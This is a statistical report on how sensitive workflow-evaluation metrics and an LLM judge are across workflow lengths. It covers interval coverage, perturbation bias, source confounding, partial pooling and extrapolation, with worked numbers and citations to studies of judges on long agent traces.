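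Arawjo's simulations cover sample sizes above and below 22 and include more extreme success rates, with seven of the 12 rates at most 10% or at least 90%. Arawjo also drew small samples from large sets of real benchmark results, treating the average over the full set as the true value. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals.

| Interval for a success rate | Simulated, 15 items | Simulated, 30 items | Real results, 15 items | Real results, 30 items |
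|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.1% | 80.3% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 85.5% | 90.9% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 95.6% |

The normal interval's poor coverage comes mostly from true rates near 0% or 100%. If a metric truly detects 98% of degraded workflows, it will flag every one in about 64% of samples of 22. In those samples, the normal interval contains only 100% and misses the true rate, so its coverage cannot exceed about 36%. This is a problem for evaluating alarms, because a good alarm should have a detection rate near 100% and a false-alarm rate near zero.

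The bootstrap does no better than the normal interval, though people often use it because it needs no formula and seems to make few assumptions. It draws new samples of 22 from the 22 observed workflows, with repeats allowed, recalculates the estimate thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. If the alarm flagged all 22 workflows, every resample also has 22 detections, so the interval shrinks to a single point, as the normal interval does.

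The bootstrap fails less badly for slopes. Its basic version doesn't correct for estimating the standard deviation from a small sample. With 22 workflows, this should make the interval about 8% narrower than the t interval and reduce its coverage to roughly 93%, assuming the differences are close to normal. Arawjo found similar coverage for average differences between paired scores on a continuous scale, the kind of quantity used to calculate a slope. Bootstrap coverage was 91.7% with 15 pairs and 93.5% with 30, compared with 94.9% and 95.0% for the t interval. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for samples under 100. One variant, the smooth bootstrap, reached the intended coverage for scores of this kind, but its intervals tended to be too wide.

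The t interval is therefore a reasonable choice for the slopes of long workflows, but its coverage is good on average and poor in some cases. For grades on a five-point scale, which resemble the judge's, coverage fell to 74% in the worst simulated scenario. Arawjo prefers a Bayesian interval for paired grades of this type, with a worst-case coverage of 87.3%. For continuous scores, the recommended method is a t interval computed on a transformed scale, which keeps the result within the possible range. The judge's interval of 0.06 to 0.58 could therefore be somewhat too narrow even if the borrowed standard deviations are right.

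## What besides chance can distort the estimate?

A confidence interval accounts for chance but not for bias. A comparison by length is biased if long workflows were damaged differently from short ones, came from different sources, or made the metric work differently. Any of these could create or hide a gap between length strata.

### One label, different doses

Kanda and colleagues round the number of edited steps up, so a "10%" deletion removes 17% of the six-step workflow in the earlier example but 12.5% of a 16-step one. The table shows the effect on an ideal Graph F1, which correctly matches every remaining step. The slopes are calculations, not published results.

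| Steps in golden workflow | Steps deleted at "10%", "30%" and "50%" | Actual severity | Slope using the labels | Slope using actual severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 20%, 40%, 60% | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 17%, 33%, 50% | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| 7 | 1, 3, 4 | 14%, 43%, 57% | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 2, 5, 8 | 12.5%, 31%, 50% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 2, 6, 10 | 10%, 30%, 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

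Based on the labels, a metric that works perfectly has a slope of 0.61 on six-step workflows and 0.81 on seven-step ones, a larger change than 14 extra steps produce.

The remedy is to regress scores on actual severity:

score = *a* − *b* × (steps deleted / steps in the golden workflow)

The regression gives each workflow its own starting level *a* and each length stratum its own slope *b*. Switching to actual severity narrows the range of slopes in the table from 0.61–0.81 to 0.70–0.79. The remaining differences arise because F1 falls faster as more steps go missing. If a share *d* of the steps is missing, ideal F1 is 2(1 − *d*)/(2 − *d*), which falls at a rate of 2/(2 − *d*)². That rate is 0.50 when no steps are missing and 0.89 when half are. Five-step workflows lose between 20% and 60% of their steps, so more of their range lies where F1 is steep. Adding a squared term to the regression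 corrects for this, as does comparing workflows at the same actual severity.

Rounding can't explain the judge's shallow slope on long workflows. For every length from 5 to 41 steps, the actual gap between the mildest and the most severe deletion is 33 to 44 percentage points, compared with a nominal 40. That could change a slope by about a sixth, but the judge's slope fell by more than half. Rounding matters more for Graph F1, because the similarity of its slopes (0.73, 0.70 and 0.69) depends partly on which lengths are common in each stratum.

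Some labels are wrong. Among the missing-steps variants with mismatched counts, 98 have one more step than they should. For a "10%" deletion from a workflow of ten steps or fewer, this means GPT-4o deleted nothing. Dropping the mismatched variants barely changes the corpus means, but a shift of 0.0022 across 4,973 workflows could come from a shift of 0.5 in only 22 of them. The released dataset marks these variants, so anyone can count how many belong to long workflows.

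The dose is less clear for compressed steps. The solved example in the prompt turns five steps into three by merging the first two and the last two. Severity counts the two steps that disappeared, although four steps changed. Merging three neighbouring steps into one would also remove two steps but change only three. GPT-4o has more ways to do either in a long workflow, and both give the same step count. Recording how many original steps went into each merge would show whether long workflows were compressed in the same way as short ones.

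### A rubric that counts missing steps

The judge's rubric counts missing steps, so a long workflow's score may have little room to fall. A "10%" deletion removes one step from a workflow of up to ten steps, two from one of 11 to 20, and three or more from anything longer. If two missing steps already count as "several", the slope of 0.32 on long workflows reflects a low starting score rather than a failure to detect missing steps.

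This is only a hypothesis, but it predicts specific scores. If long workflows with half their steps missing score about the same as the rest of the corpus, 0.32 on the scale from 0 to 1, then a slope of 0.32 implies a mean of 0.45 at the mildest severity, or 2.2 points out of 5. The same calculation for the middle stratum gives 0.66, or 3.3 points. A judge that overlooks missing steps in long workflows could have the same slope with scores that fall from 0.90 to 0.77. An alarm set at 0.75 would catch most of the damaged workflows if the scores start at 0.45 and probably miss most of them if they start at 0.90. The paper publishes only slopes for the long stratum, so readers can't tell which starting score is closer to the truth.

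The hypothesis can also be tested without long workflows, because rounding happens to produce useful pairs. All the variants in the table are labeled "10%".

| Workflows compared | Steps missing | Actual severity | Prediction if the judge counts steps | Prediction if the judge weighs the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 12 steps | 1 and 2 | 17% in both | 12-step workflows score lower | same score |
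| 7 and 14 steps | 1 and 2 | 14% in both | 14-step workflows score lower | same score |
| 5 and 10 steps | 1 and 1 | 20% and 10% | same score | 5-step workflows score lower |

These lengths all fall in the two larger strata. With 100 workflows of each length and the judge's usual spread of 0.21, a difference between two lengths would have a standard error of about 0.03. The rubric's scores for "only one minor step missing" and "several key steps" differ by 0.4, so even a weak tendency to count should be detectable. Like the earlier check on noise, this test requires the judge's scores for individual variants or new calls to the judge.

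The published slopes offer a little evidence for and against this explanation. The judge's slope for compressed steps also falls in the long stratum, from 0.79 to 0.55, as expected if the judge treats merged steps as missing. But for missing steps, the slope is slightly higher in the middle stratum than in the short one (0.85 against 0.78), even though workflows of 11 to 15 steps already lose two steps at "10%". This counterevidence is fairly weak, because the corpus is so skewed toward short workflows that most of the middle stratum probably has ten steps or fewer.

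If the hypothesis is right, the fix is to write the rubric in terms of proportions, for example by giving 4 points when about a tenth of the steps are missing.

### Length or source?

Two of the seven source datasets, WikiHow's how-to guides and ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, supply 86% of the golden workflows. Kanda and colleagues don't say which sources the 22 long workflows come from. If most come from one source, a difference in sensitivity between long and short workflows could be due to the source rather than the length.

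A step also means different things in different sources, so workflows with the same number of steps can have little else in common. According to *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation*, the team had GPT-4 write one step per function call for ToolBench and ToolAlpaca, two collections of tool-use tasks. The team reformatted WikiHow's existing lists of steps. For ALFWorld and similar simulations, GPT-4 wrote the steps at a fixed level of detail from hand-made examples, and workflows for the same kind of task resemble one another.

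A run's length can be strongly linked to the dataset it comes from. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 250 runs from each of four datasets. Its published percentages imply that 111 runs have 16 steps or more. About half of these come from τ²-Bench, which consists of long conversations with users, and only 5% come from HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several documents. Comparing long runs with short ones across the whole benchmark would therefore largely mean comparing conversations with factual questions.

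Standardisation removes this kind of distortion by giving every length the same mix of sources:

standardised slope = sum over sources of (fixed weight of the source) × (slope for that source at that length)

In an invented example, a metric's slope is 0.9 on source A and 0.3 on source B, regardless of workflow length. If short workflows are 90% A and long ones are 90% B, the raw slopes are 0.84 for short workflows and 0.36 for long ones. Length seems to more than halve the metric's sensitivity, although it has no effect. If the sources are given the same weights at both lengths, the slopes are identical.

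The choice of weights matters most when one stratum has few examples. In this example, about two of the 22 long workflows would come from source A. Giving source A a weight of 90%, to match the short workflows, would make the estimate depend almost entirely on those two. With the judge's spread of scores, the standard error would triple, from 0.12 to about 0.37. Reweighting the short workflows to match the long ones is much better, because there are thousands of short workflows. The long-stratum estimate then stays the same, and the comparison shows whether short workflows from the same mix of sources would have given the same slope.

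Matching also adjusts for these differences, but case by case. For each long workflow, one picks perhaps ten shorter ones from the same source and with the same shape (a simple chain, or a graph with branches) and compares the slopes. Neither method works for a source that has no short workflows, because the effects of length and source can't then be separated, and neither can adjust for unrecorded differences.

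Adjusting for several properties at once soon leaves too few examples of each combination. The simulations in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* divide agent runs into 48 cells by length, type of task and amount of tool use. A cell qualifies only if it has at least five human-labelled successes and five failures. The qualifying cells cover only 21% of the runs of interest with 600 labels, and 80% with 4,800. With 22 workflows, one can try to adjust for little more than source and perhaps branching.

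A more direct check is to shorten the long workflows. For example, the first eight steps of a 20-step workflow can serve as a golden workflow, damaged in the usual way. This changes the length but keeps the source and writing style the same. The shortened workflow may no longer be a complete task, but this should matter mainly for the judge, since most of these metrics only compare texts and graphs.

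### Metrics that work differently on long workflows

BERTScore pairs steps by position, so after a deletion the pairs are right only up to the first missing step. If the deleted steps are random, on average 1/(*k* + 1) of the pairs are still right after *k* deletions, regardless of the workflow's length. A "10%" deletion removes one step from a six-step workflow, which leaves half of the pairs right on average, and two steps from a 20-step workflow, which leaves a third.

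However, the deletions may not be random. The prompt tells GPT-4o to remove a given number of steps without specifying which, and its solved example removes the last one. Elsewhere, the paper says that the perturbations act on neighbouring steps. If GPT-4o tends to trim the ends of short workflows and delete from the middle of long ones, BERTScore will differ with length at the same severity. For workflows with half their steps deleted, Kanda and colleagues found that BERTScore averages 0.78 when it compares only one or two pairs of steps and 0.58 when it compares six or more. Listing the positions of the deleted steps by workflow length would show how much of this difference comes from which steps GPT-4o deletes.

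Metrics that match steps by meaning can pair the wrong steps. A reworded step has five wrong steps it could match in a six-step workflow and 29 in a 30-step workflow, some of which may be very similar. Kendall's tau for description changes can be used to check for such errors, because paraphrasing doesn't change the order of the steps and the slope should therefore be 0. On long workflows the slope is 0.27. If that isn't chance, it must come from steps that the metric paired wrongly or failed to pair, or from variants in which GPT-4o changed more than the wording. Each step of a paraphrased workflow corresponds to the step in the same position in the original, so one can rescore the variants with the correct pairs and see whether the slope disappears. It would also help to rescore them with a similarity cut-off of 0.6, which Qiao and colleagues used for their own evaluation, instead of 0.8.

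A single ordering error also lowers tau less in a long workflow, because tau compares every pair of steps. A six-step workflow has 15 pairs and a 20-step one has 190, so swapping two neighbouring steps lowers tau by 0.13 in the first and by 0.01 in the second. The benchmark has no reordering perturbation, but a team that adds one should swap a fixed share of the steps, or length will appear to make the metric less sensitive.

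### Do judges get worse on longer traces?

Most of the evidence on judges and length concerns agent trajectories. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* repeats figures from an earlier analysis of web agents that show the largest drop in how often judges pass successful runs. Three judges passed 84% to 88% of the successful runs in the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% of those in the longest. The paper calls this a fall in sensitivity because it treats success as the thing to detect. For an alarm meant to catch failures, it is a rise in the false alarm rate, from 12–16% to 52–82%. The longest third includes runs described as "capped", presumably because they hit a step limit, and successes among those may be unusual. The paper warns that the figures don't show that length alone caused the drop.

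A judge that rejects most long runs will also reject most of the bad ones, so its detection rate could rise with length even as it gets worse at telling good runs from bad. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on correct runs, which guards against this if done separately for each range of lengths.

Other studies measure whether a model can find errors inside a trace. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 148 traces in which people had marked 841 errors. The models located errors less accurately as the input got longer (correlation −0.38, or −0.51 by rank), and some traces were too long to fit into the models. The traces come from two task sets. Those from the software-fixing set average more than 600,000 tokens (word fragments), about twice as many as those from the other. If the correlation pools the two sets, some of it may reflect the kind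 of task rather than length.

Those inputs are also far longer than any the workflow judge receives. Kanda and colleagues say a judge call costs at most a cent, which at their quoted price buys no more than 4,000 tokens of input. The shortest trace in *TRAIL* has about 21,000. A plan with 41 short steps is therefore very unlikely to exceed the judge's input limit, though the judge could still confuse one step with another.

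*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) offers some support for that possibility. A plain language-model judge identified the step that caused a failure in 2% to 4% of cases, while a system that first converts the trace into a graph of aligned steps did so in 28% to 31%. The paper attributes the judge's poor result to confusion about step positions in long traces, but the comparison is between two methods, not between long and short traces.

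A random guess is also less likely to find the right step in a longer log, which complicates the results of *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). The paper sorts failure logs into five bands by length, from 5–17 steps to 93–130, and accuracy at naming the decisive step drops to nearly zero in the longest band. The percentages published for these logs imply a total of about 58, or roughly a dozen per band if the bands were equal. Getting none of 12 right would still be compatible with a true accuracy of 22%.

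The same paper reports results for logs of at most ten steps from other agent systems. Given the right answer to the task and the whole log at once, GPT-4o named the decisive step in 12.5% of the short logs and 5.3% of the long ones. Random guessing would have achieved 19.1% and 4.2%. GPT-4o's accuracy was less than half as high on the long logs, yet it was slightly better than guessing on those and worse than guessing on the short ones. Comparisons across log lengths should therefore report the margin over guessing.

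Fan and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they looked at the longest quarter of runs within each dataset, which keeps the source fixed. Models had to label every step as correct, neutral or wrong. Every model did worse on the longest runs, with accuracy 4 to 13 percentage points lower at labelling steps and 11 to 22 points lower at finding the first error.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Failed runs are longer than successful ones in three of the four datasets and contain many more wrong steps. Fan and colleagues also found that the models are biased toward calling steps correct, so long runs may be harder to judge partly because they contain more errors to miss. Comparing long and short runs with the same share of wrong steps would separate the two effects.

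Together these studies make it quite plausible that judges are less reliable on longer inputs. But none measures how a judge's score responds to damage of known size, so they can't establish whether the workflow judge's slope should be 0.3 or 0.8 at 20 steps.

### Where the strata begin and end

Kanda and colleagues do not explain why they drew the boundaries at 8 and 16 steps. Nothing suggests that they picked them to produce a striking result, and they play down the gaps they found. But choosing boundaries after looking at the scores would bias the comparison, because someone who tries several is likely to keep the one with the largest gap. If length had no effect, trying five boundaries would raise the chance of a false finding from 5% to as much as 23%, though the real figure would be lower because the groups overlap. It is safest to fix the boundary before scoring anything, based on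 the lengths of the workflows that the team runs.

A relative boundary can also mislead because it falls at different lengths in different datasets. Judging from the published percentages, the longest quarter of runs in Fan and colleagues' benchmark starts at fewer than eight steps for HotpotQA and at about 16 for τ²-Bench. Some of their "long" HotpotQA runs would count as short in the workflow corpus.

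The top stratum of the workflow corpus is also so broad that "10%" severity removes anywhere from two steps to five. An average slope of 0.32 could mean that the judge responds weakly at every length above 15 steps, or that the slope is 0.70 for the nine shortest workflows and 0.06 for the 13 longest, with a sharp decline at about 20 steps. The paper describes those 13 as having "20 or more" steps in one place and more than 20 in another, so this boundary is slightly uncertain. With the spread assumed earlier, the standard errors of the two slopes would be about 0.19 and 0.16, so only a split this large would be detectable.

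Narrower strata would mix fewer lengths but contain even fewer workflows. Qiao and colleagues had this problem when they plotted GPT-4's performance at writing workflows against the number of steps. Its scores tended to decline with length, with occasional spikes that they attribute to uneven samples. Boundaries between strata can be avoided by plotting each workflow's drop in score against its length and fitting a smooth curve through all 4,973 points. The plot should show the 22 long workflows as individual points, so readers can see how few determine the right-hand end of the curve.

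## Can well-sampled groups improve the estimate for a rare one?

For missing steps, the judge's slope is 0.32 on the 22 long workflows, with a standard error of about 0.12, and 0.80 on the whole corpus. If length makes little difference, 0.80 may be the better guess for long workflows too, since it comes from thousands of examples. Partial pooling compromises between the two figures by moving the estimate for a group with few examples toward those for the other groups. It moves the estimate further when the estimate is uncertain or when the groups usually resemble one another.

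Pooling has worked well in evaluations that cover dozens of groups. For the judge, though, it can give almost any estimate between 0.32 and 0.80, depending on an assumption that can barely be tested with the corpus. The pooled slopes below were calculated for this report, not by Kanda and colleagues. They rely on the standard error of 0.12, which assumes that scores vary as much for long workflows as for the others.

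### How partial pooling works

The method needs one new quantity, the spread. This is the standard deviation of the strata's true slopes, the ones that unlimited examples of each length would reveal. The stratum's own estimate gets the weight

weight = spread² / (spread² + standard error²)

and the average of the other strata gets the rest:

pooled slope = weight × own estimate + (1 − weight) × average.

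The overall slope of 0.80 can serve as the average, because the 22 workflows barely affect it. Suppose that true slopes typically differ from this average by 0.05. The squared spread is 0.0025 and the squared standard error is 0.0144, so the workflows' own slope of 0.32 gets a weight of 0.0025 / 0.0169, or 15%. The pooled slope is then 0.15 × 0.32 + 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.73. If true slopes typically differ from the average by 0.30 instead, the weight rises to 86% and the pooled slope falls to 0.39.

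| Assumed spread | Weight on the long workflows' own slope | Pooled slope | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15% | 0.73 | 0.64 to 0.82 |
| 0.10 | 41% | 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 74% | 0.45 | 0.25 to 0.65 |
| 0.30 | 86% | 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.60 |
| No pooling | 100% | 0.32 | 0.06 to 0.58 |

The pooled intervals treat the spread and the average as known, so the standard error of the pooled slope is the stratum's own standard error times the square root of the weight.

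Pooling at a spread of 0.05 gives the narrowest interval in the table, and that interval lies entirely above the one from the long workflows alone. A team that needs a slope of at least 0.6 would accept the judge based on the first row and reject it based on the last, even though both rows use the same 22 workflows and scores.

### How much do strata differ?

The two well-sampled strata have slopes of 0.78 and 0.85, which gives a standard deviation of 0.05. But two values are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If true slopes are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.02 to 1.6, which covers every row of the table and extends far beyond it.

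The long stratum provides a third value, but the answer then depends on how much weight that value gets. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a formula for the spread that weights each group by its size. Applied to the three strata, this formula gives a spread of 0.07 and a pooled slope of 0.65, because the long stratum has only 0.44% of the weight. Weighting the strata equally gives a spread of 0.28 and a pooled slope of 0.38. Both formulas estimate the squared spread without bias if the model is right.

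Herlihy and colleagues also use a version of the James–Stein estimator, a classical shrinkage rule. The amount of shrinkage is proportional to the number of groups minus three, so with three strata there is none and the slope stays at 0.32. Three reasonable procedures therefore give estimates of 0.65, 0.38 and 0.32 from the same three slopes.

Instead of assuming a single spread, a Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution of how plausible each spread is before seeing the slopes. With a half-normal prior, spreads near zero are the most plausible and those beyond about twice a chosen scale are unlikely. A scale of 0.05 gives a pooled slope of about 0.62, and a scale of 0.30 gives about 0.40. These are closer together than 0.73 and 0.39 because the analysis also uses the observed slopes to judge which spreads are plausible. The three observed slopes are about 24 times as probable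 with a spread of 0.30 as with 0.05, though nearly all of that evidence comes from the long stratum.

Using a flat prior on the squared spread to avoid the choice doesn't work with only three groups, as here, because it leaves so much weight on enormous spreads that the calculation has no finite answer. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) uses this prior in some of its models, but those cover 34 or 63 groups.

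The other metrics help somewhat. Across all metrics and perturbations, none of the 21 gaps between the short and middle strata exceeds 0.15. Together they imply a typical spread of about 0.05, which is probably the best argument for a pooled slope of 0.73. But these gaps compare workflows of 5 to 7 steps with workflows that mostly have around ten steps or fewer, so they are weak evidence of how much a 25-step workflow differs from either.

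Reporting a range is therefore better than reporting a single pooled slope. Ideally, someone who knows the metric would name the smallest and largest plausible spread before seeing the long workflows' result, and the report would include the pooled slope for each. For spreads of 0.05 to 0.30, the pooled slope ranges from 0.39 to 0.73.

### How well pooling works in tests

Statisticians developed pooling for problems with many groups. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein showed that with three or more averages to estimate, shrinking all of them toward a fixed point gives a smaller expected total squared error than using them unchanged. In the 1970s, Bradley Efron and Carl Morris explained such rules as empirical Bayes, which estimates the average and spread across groups from the groups' own data. James and Stein's guarantee covers the total error, so the estimate for an individual group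 can still get worse.

Survey researchers face a similar problem, called small area estimation, when a national survey reaches only a few people in each district. The standard model, published by Robert Fay and Roger Herriot in 1979, uses the same weight as above but pulls each district's estimate toward a prediction from the district's known characteristics instead of a common average. For example, it pulls a poor district's estimate toward the value expected for a poor district.

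Herlihy and colleagues apply this idea to AI systems with a method called structured regression. It predicts a group's result from features of the group and adds an adjustment specific to that group. A penalty shrinks the coefficients, and cross-validation sets its strength. The estimates range from each group's own figure, with no penalty, to a single figure for all groups, with a very large one. For workflow metrics, the features could include the source dataset and whether the workflow has branches.

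To test the method, Herlihy and colleagues built a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They treated the results on 73,988 hospital admissions as the truth and drew 20 evaluation sets of 5,000 admissions from them. They divided each set by race, age and gender into 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 observations. Structured regression and two simpler shrinkage methods were all substantially more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals from structured regression were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as intended.

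*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses a separate spread for each attribute, such as age or sex, and for their combinations. It chooses the spreads that minimise an estimate of the total error, computed from the same data without setting any aside. It can also use results from other organisations that evaluate the same model. In one test, the team trained an income classifier on census data from California and estimated its error for demographic groups in 50 other states and territories. Sharing results across them halved the typical estimation error compared with separate estimates and increased it in only two. In a test of speech recognition, sharing cut the estimation error by a factor of 2 to 3.5 in all 20 clusters of recordings.

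The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built software for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes models with several levels, such as repeated answers within questions and questions within subject areas, where each level can have its own spread. For an alarm, such a model would treat each workflow as flagged or missed and pool the strata's log-odds of detection. Luettgau and colleagues recommend such models even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where they consider t-tests unreliable. They also list the choice of prior as the analyst's decision, and with three strata it matters a great deal.

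A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares these models with a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters of related results. In a benchmark of AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. Such stability is useful, but it doesn't show that an estimate is accurate. The pooled slope of 0.73 is also very stable, because the long workflows contribute only 15% of it.

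Kawano and colleagues provide the most relevant test, because their groups had about as few examples as the long stratum. They estimated a language model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 questions each, then compared the estimates with the full results. Separate estimates had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, and pulling them toward a common average barely reduced it. The error fell to 5.9 points when the team also used how often earlier models had answered each question correctly and pooled related task types more strongly. Two weaker sources of information reduced it only to 7.0 and 7.2 points. Pooling therefore helped mainly when the evaluators knew something that distinguished one group from another.

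The same team proposes a cross-validation score for comparing pooling methods when the true values are unknown. It is based on the error of each method's estimates against held-out data, corrected for the noise in that data. In one sample of rated chatbot replies, the score ranked seven methods in the same order as their true errors. But the score is an average over all groups, weighted in this case by size, so on the workflow corpus a method could estimate the long stratum badly and still have the best score.

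These tests show how pooling performs when ordinary groups happen to have few examples. Khodak and colleagues excluded groups with fewer than 40 examples from their true values and made the remaining groups small by subsampling. Herlihy and colleagues also drew their small evaluation sets from a much larger one. Nobody can run the same test on a group that is rare in the full data, because its true value is unknown.

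### Are long workflows just another stratum?

The simple formula assumes that strata are exchangeable, meaning that there is no prior reason to expect a higher slope in one than in another. Long workflows don't meet this condition. They lie at one end of an ordered scale, so if the slope changes steadily with length, their slope will differ from the average more than that of most other strata. The judge's slope may also depend on length because its rubric seems to be based on the number of missing steps rather than their share of the workflow.

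If long workflows differ from the others, pooling can make the estimate worse. With an assumed spread of 0.05, the pooled slope has a smaller expected squared error than the stratum's own estimate only if the true slope is within 0.14 of the average, so a below-average slope must be above about 0.66. With an assumed spread of 0.30, pooling helps if the true slope is within 0.44 of the average, but it changes the estimate very little.

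The result for long workflows is evidence against the smaller spread. If that spread were right, the slope for a stratum with this standard error would typically be about 0.13 from the average. The judge's slope on long workflows is 0.48 away, 3.7 times as far. With a spread of 0.30, the typical distance would be 0.32, and the observed slope would not be unusual.

The prior can also include the suspicion that long workflows are different. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that they behave like the rest, with a spread of 0.05, and a 20% chance that they are different, with a spread of 0.50. A slope of 0.32 is about 150 times as probable if they are different, so the chance that they are rises to 97%. The pooled slope is then 0.36, which is close to the unpooled estimate even though the prior favored pooling.

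That conclusion depends heavily on the standard error. If it were 0.24 instead of 0.12, the chance that long workflows are different would rise only to 34%, and the pooled slope would be 0.65. Computing the actual standard error from the judge's 22 pairs of scores would therefore help more than using a more sophisticated pooling method.

A test that finds no difference between strata doesn't justify pooling them. Herlihy and colleagues detected no variation between groups in the false negative rate, the share of positive cases that the model missed. The intervals were so wide that they concluded the samples were too small, and they explicitly declined to call the groups equal.

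Pooling also tends to understate differences between groups, which is a problem when evaluators want to know whether one group is worse off. Khodak and colleagues warn that their method has this bias and could make a system look fairer than it is. In the speech recognition data that Herlihy and colleagues analysed, Black men had the highest error rates and white women the lowest, and structured regression moved both estimates toward the middle. Pooling the judge's slope likewise makes a possible failure on long workflows look milder.

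The estimate for long workflows could be pulled toward either of two better targets. One is the slope predicted by a curve fitted across lengths, though this requires an assumption about the curve's shape. The other is the slope from other teams' long workflows. Teams that use the same judge could share their mean slope and number of workflows for each length, roughly as Khodak and colleagues do with groups across states. Their method beat the single-organisation methods even with data from just one other source, and it needs only summary figures, so nobody would have to disclose the workflows themselves. This approach assumes that the judge treats long workflows similarly across teams, which is easier to defend than assuming that it treats workflows of 25 steps like those of six.

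Neither target helps if the 22 workflows are unrepresentative. When Kawano and colleagues simulated a sample that overrepresented replies users had rejected, the 95% intervals contained the true values much less often than they should have.

### What a pooled slope can be used for

Pooled figures are useful for surveying many strata at once, because they keep the strata with the fewest examples from dominating the list of best and worst results by chance. They can also help a team decide where to collect more examples. In medicine, *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) applies pooling in a similarly limited way, to exploratory checks of whether a treatment works consistently across 10 to 30 subgroups chosen in advance. It also cites evidence from identical late-stage trials that pooled estimates can predict results better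 than standard estimates.

Shorter workflows contribute 85% of the pooled slope of 0.73, so it is not evidence that the judge works on long ones. The team can check whether its decision would change if it used only the long workflows' own estimate. If it would, the decision depends on the assumption that long workflows resemble the others, and the team should defend that assumption directly.

Readers can only judge a pooled figure if they know how much of it is borrowed. The most direct measure is one minus the weight, which is 85% at a spread of 0.05 and 14% at 0.30. Another is the number of extra long workflows that would add as much information as the pooling does:

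equivalent extra workflows = 22 × standard error² / spread².

At a spread of 0.05 this comes to 127, almost six times the number of long workflows in the corpus. At 0.30 it is between three and four. Attributing the first figure to "22 workflows plus pooling" would badly understate how much the assumption contributes.

The report should also state the pooling formula. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026), a study of clinical AI, keeps pooling as a secondary analysis and specifies the exact estimator, variance formula and any small-sample correction in an appendix. For the judge, an adequate entry could read: "For workflows of 16 or more steps, the slope for missing steps is 0.32, estimated from 22 workflows (95% interval 0.06 to 0.58). Pooling with shorter workflows gives a slope between 0.39 (spread of 0.30, with 14% of the weight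 from shorter workflows) and 0.73 (spread of 0.05, with 85%)."

Such an entry would be much less contentious for some metrics. Graph F1 has a slope of 0.69 on long workflows and 0.72 overall, so any amount of pooling gives nearly the same answer. BERTScore's slope for compressed steps is 0.68 on long workflows and 0.23 overall, and the same two spreads give pooled slopes of 0.55 and 0.26. That range is also wide, but the gap between the long-workflow and overall slopes could easily be noise. Pooling also makes the metric look less sensitive, so a team that relied on the pooled figure would at least err on the side of caution.

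## Can sensitivity be extrapolated to greater length?

Partial pooling treats length strata as interchangeable, whereas a curve fitted across lengths uses their order. If sensitivity changes slightly between six and ten steps, the curve extends that trend to give a guess for 24 steps, and even for 60, where the corpus has no workflows. The weakness is that short workflows can't determine the curve's shape at greater lengths.

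### A line fitted to log length

The simplest curve is a straight line. Each golden workflow contributes its length and its own sensitivity slope. The regression finds the *a* and *b* that best fit

slope = *a* + *b* × log₂(length).

With the logarithm, each doubling of length changes the slope by the same amount *b*, whether from 5 steps to 10 or from 20 to 40. That seems more plausible than assuming that one extra step matters as much at 20 steps as at 5, but it is still an assumption.

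The uncertainty of the fitted line depends on where one reads it. At a log length of *x*₀,

standard error = *s* × √(1/*n* + (*x*₀ − *x̄*)² / *S*)

where *s* is the standard deviation of individual workflows' slopes around the line, *n* is the number of workflows, *x̄* is their average log length and *S* is the sum of their squared distances from *x̄*. The second term grows with distance from the average, so the interval is narrowest where the data are and widens on both sides. It describes the average slope at a given length. Individual workflows vary much more.

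Kanda and colleagues don't fit a line like this, but their table allows a rough fit for the judge's sensitivity to missing steps. The calculation below treats the workflows in the three strata as having 6, 10 and 24 steps. Like the earlier check on noise, it uses the corpus-wide spread of scores, which gives *s* = 0.58.

| Length | Fitted slope | 95% interval | Measured slope in that stratum |
|---|---|---|---|
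| 6 steps | 0.79 | 0.77 to 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 10 steps | 0.82 | 0.79 to 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 24 steps | 0.88 | 0.79 to 0.97 | 0.32 |
| 48 steps | 0.93 | 0.79 to 1.06 | no data |
| 100 steps | 0.97 | 0.78 to 1.17 | no data |

At 24 steps the interval is far from the measured 0.32, even though the fit includes the 22 long workflows. Shorter workflows outnumber them 225 to one and so largely determine the line. At 100 steps, more than twice the length of any workflow in the corpus, the lower limit is still 0.78. The formula for the interval assumes that the true relationship is a straight line and measures only how precisely the data determine that line. With almost 5,000 workflows, the interval is narrow even if the true relationship is not a straight line.

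Each long workflow nevertheless has a lot of individual influence. Leverage measures this influence as the share of the fitted value at an example's length that comes from that example. It equals the expression under the square root above, with the example's log length as *x*₀. In this fit, a 24-step workflow has about 25 times the leverage of a six-step one. In a small corpus of 40 six-step workflows and two 24-step ones, the line passes exactly through the average of the two long workflows, so each of them determines half of the fitted value at 24 steps. A single badly damaged variant could turn a rising trend into a falling one.

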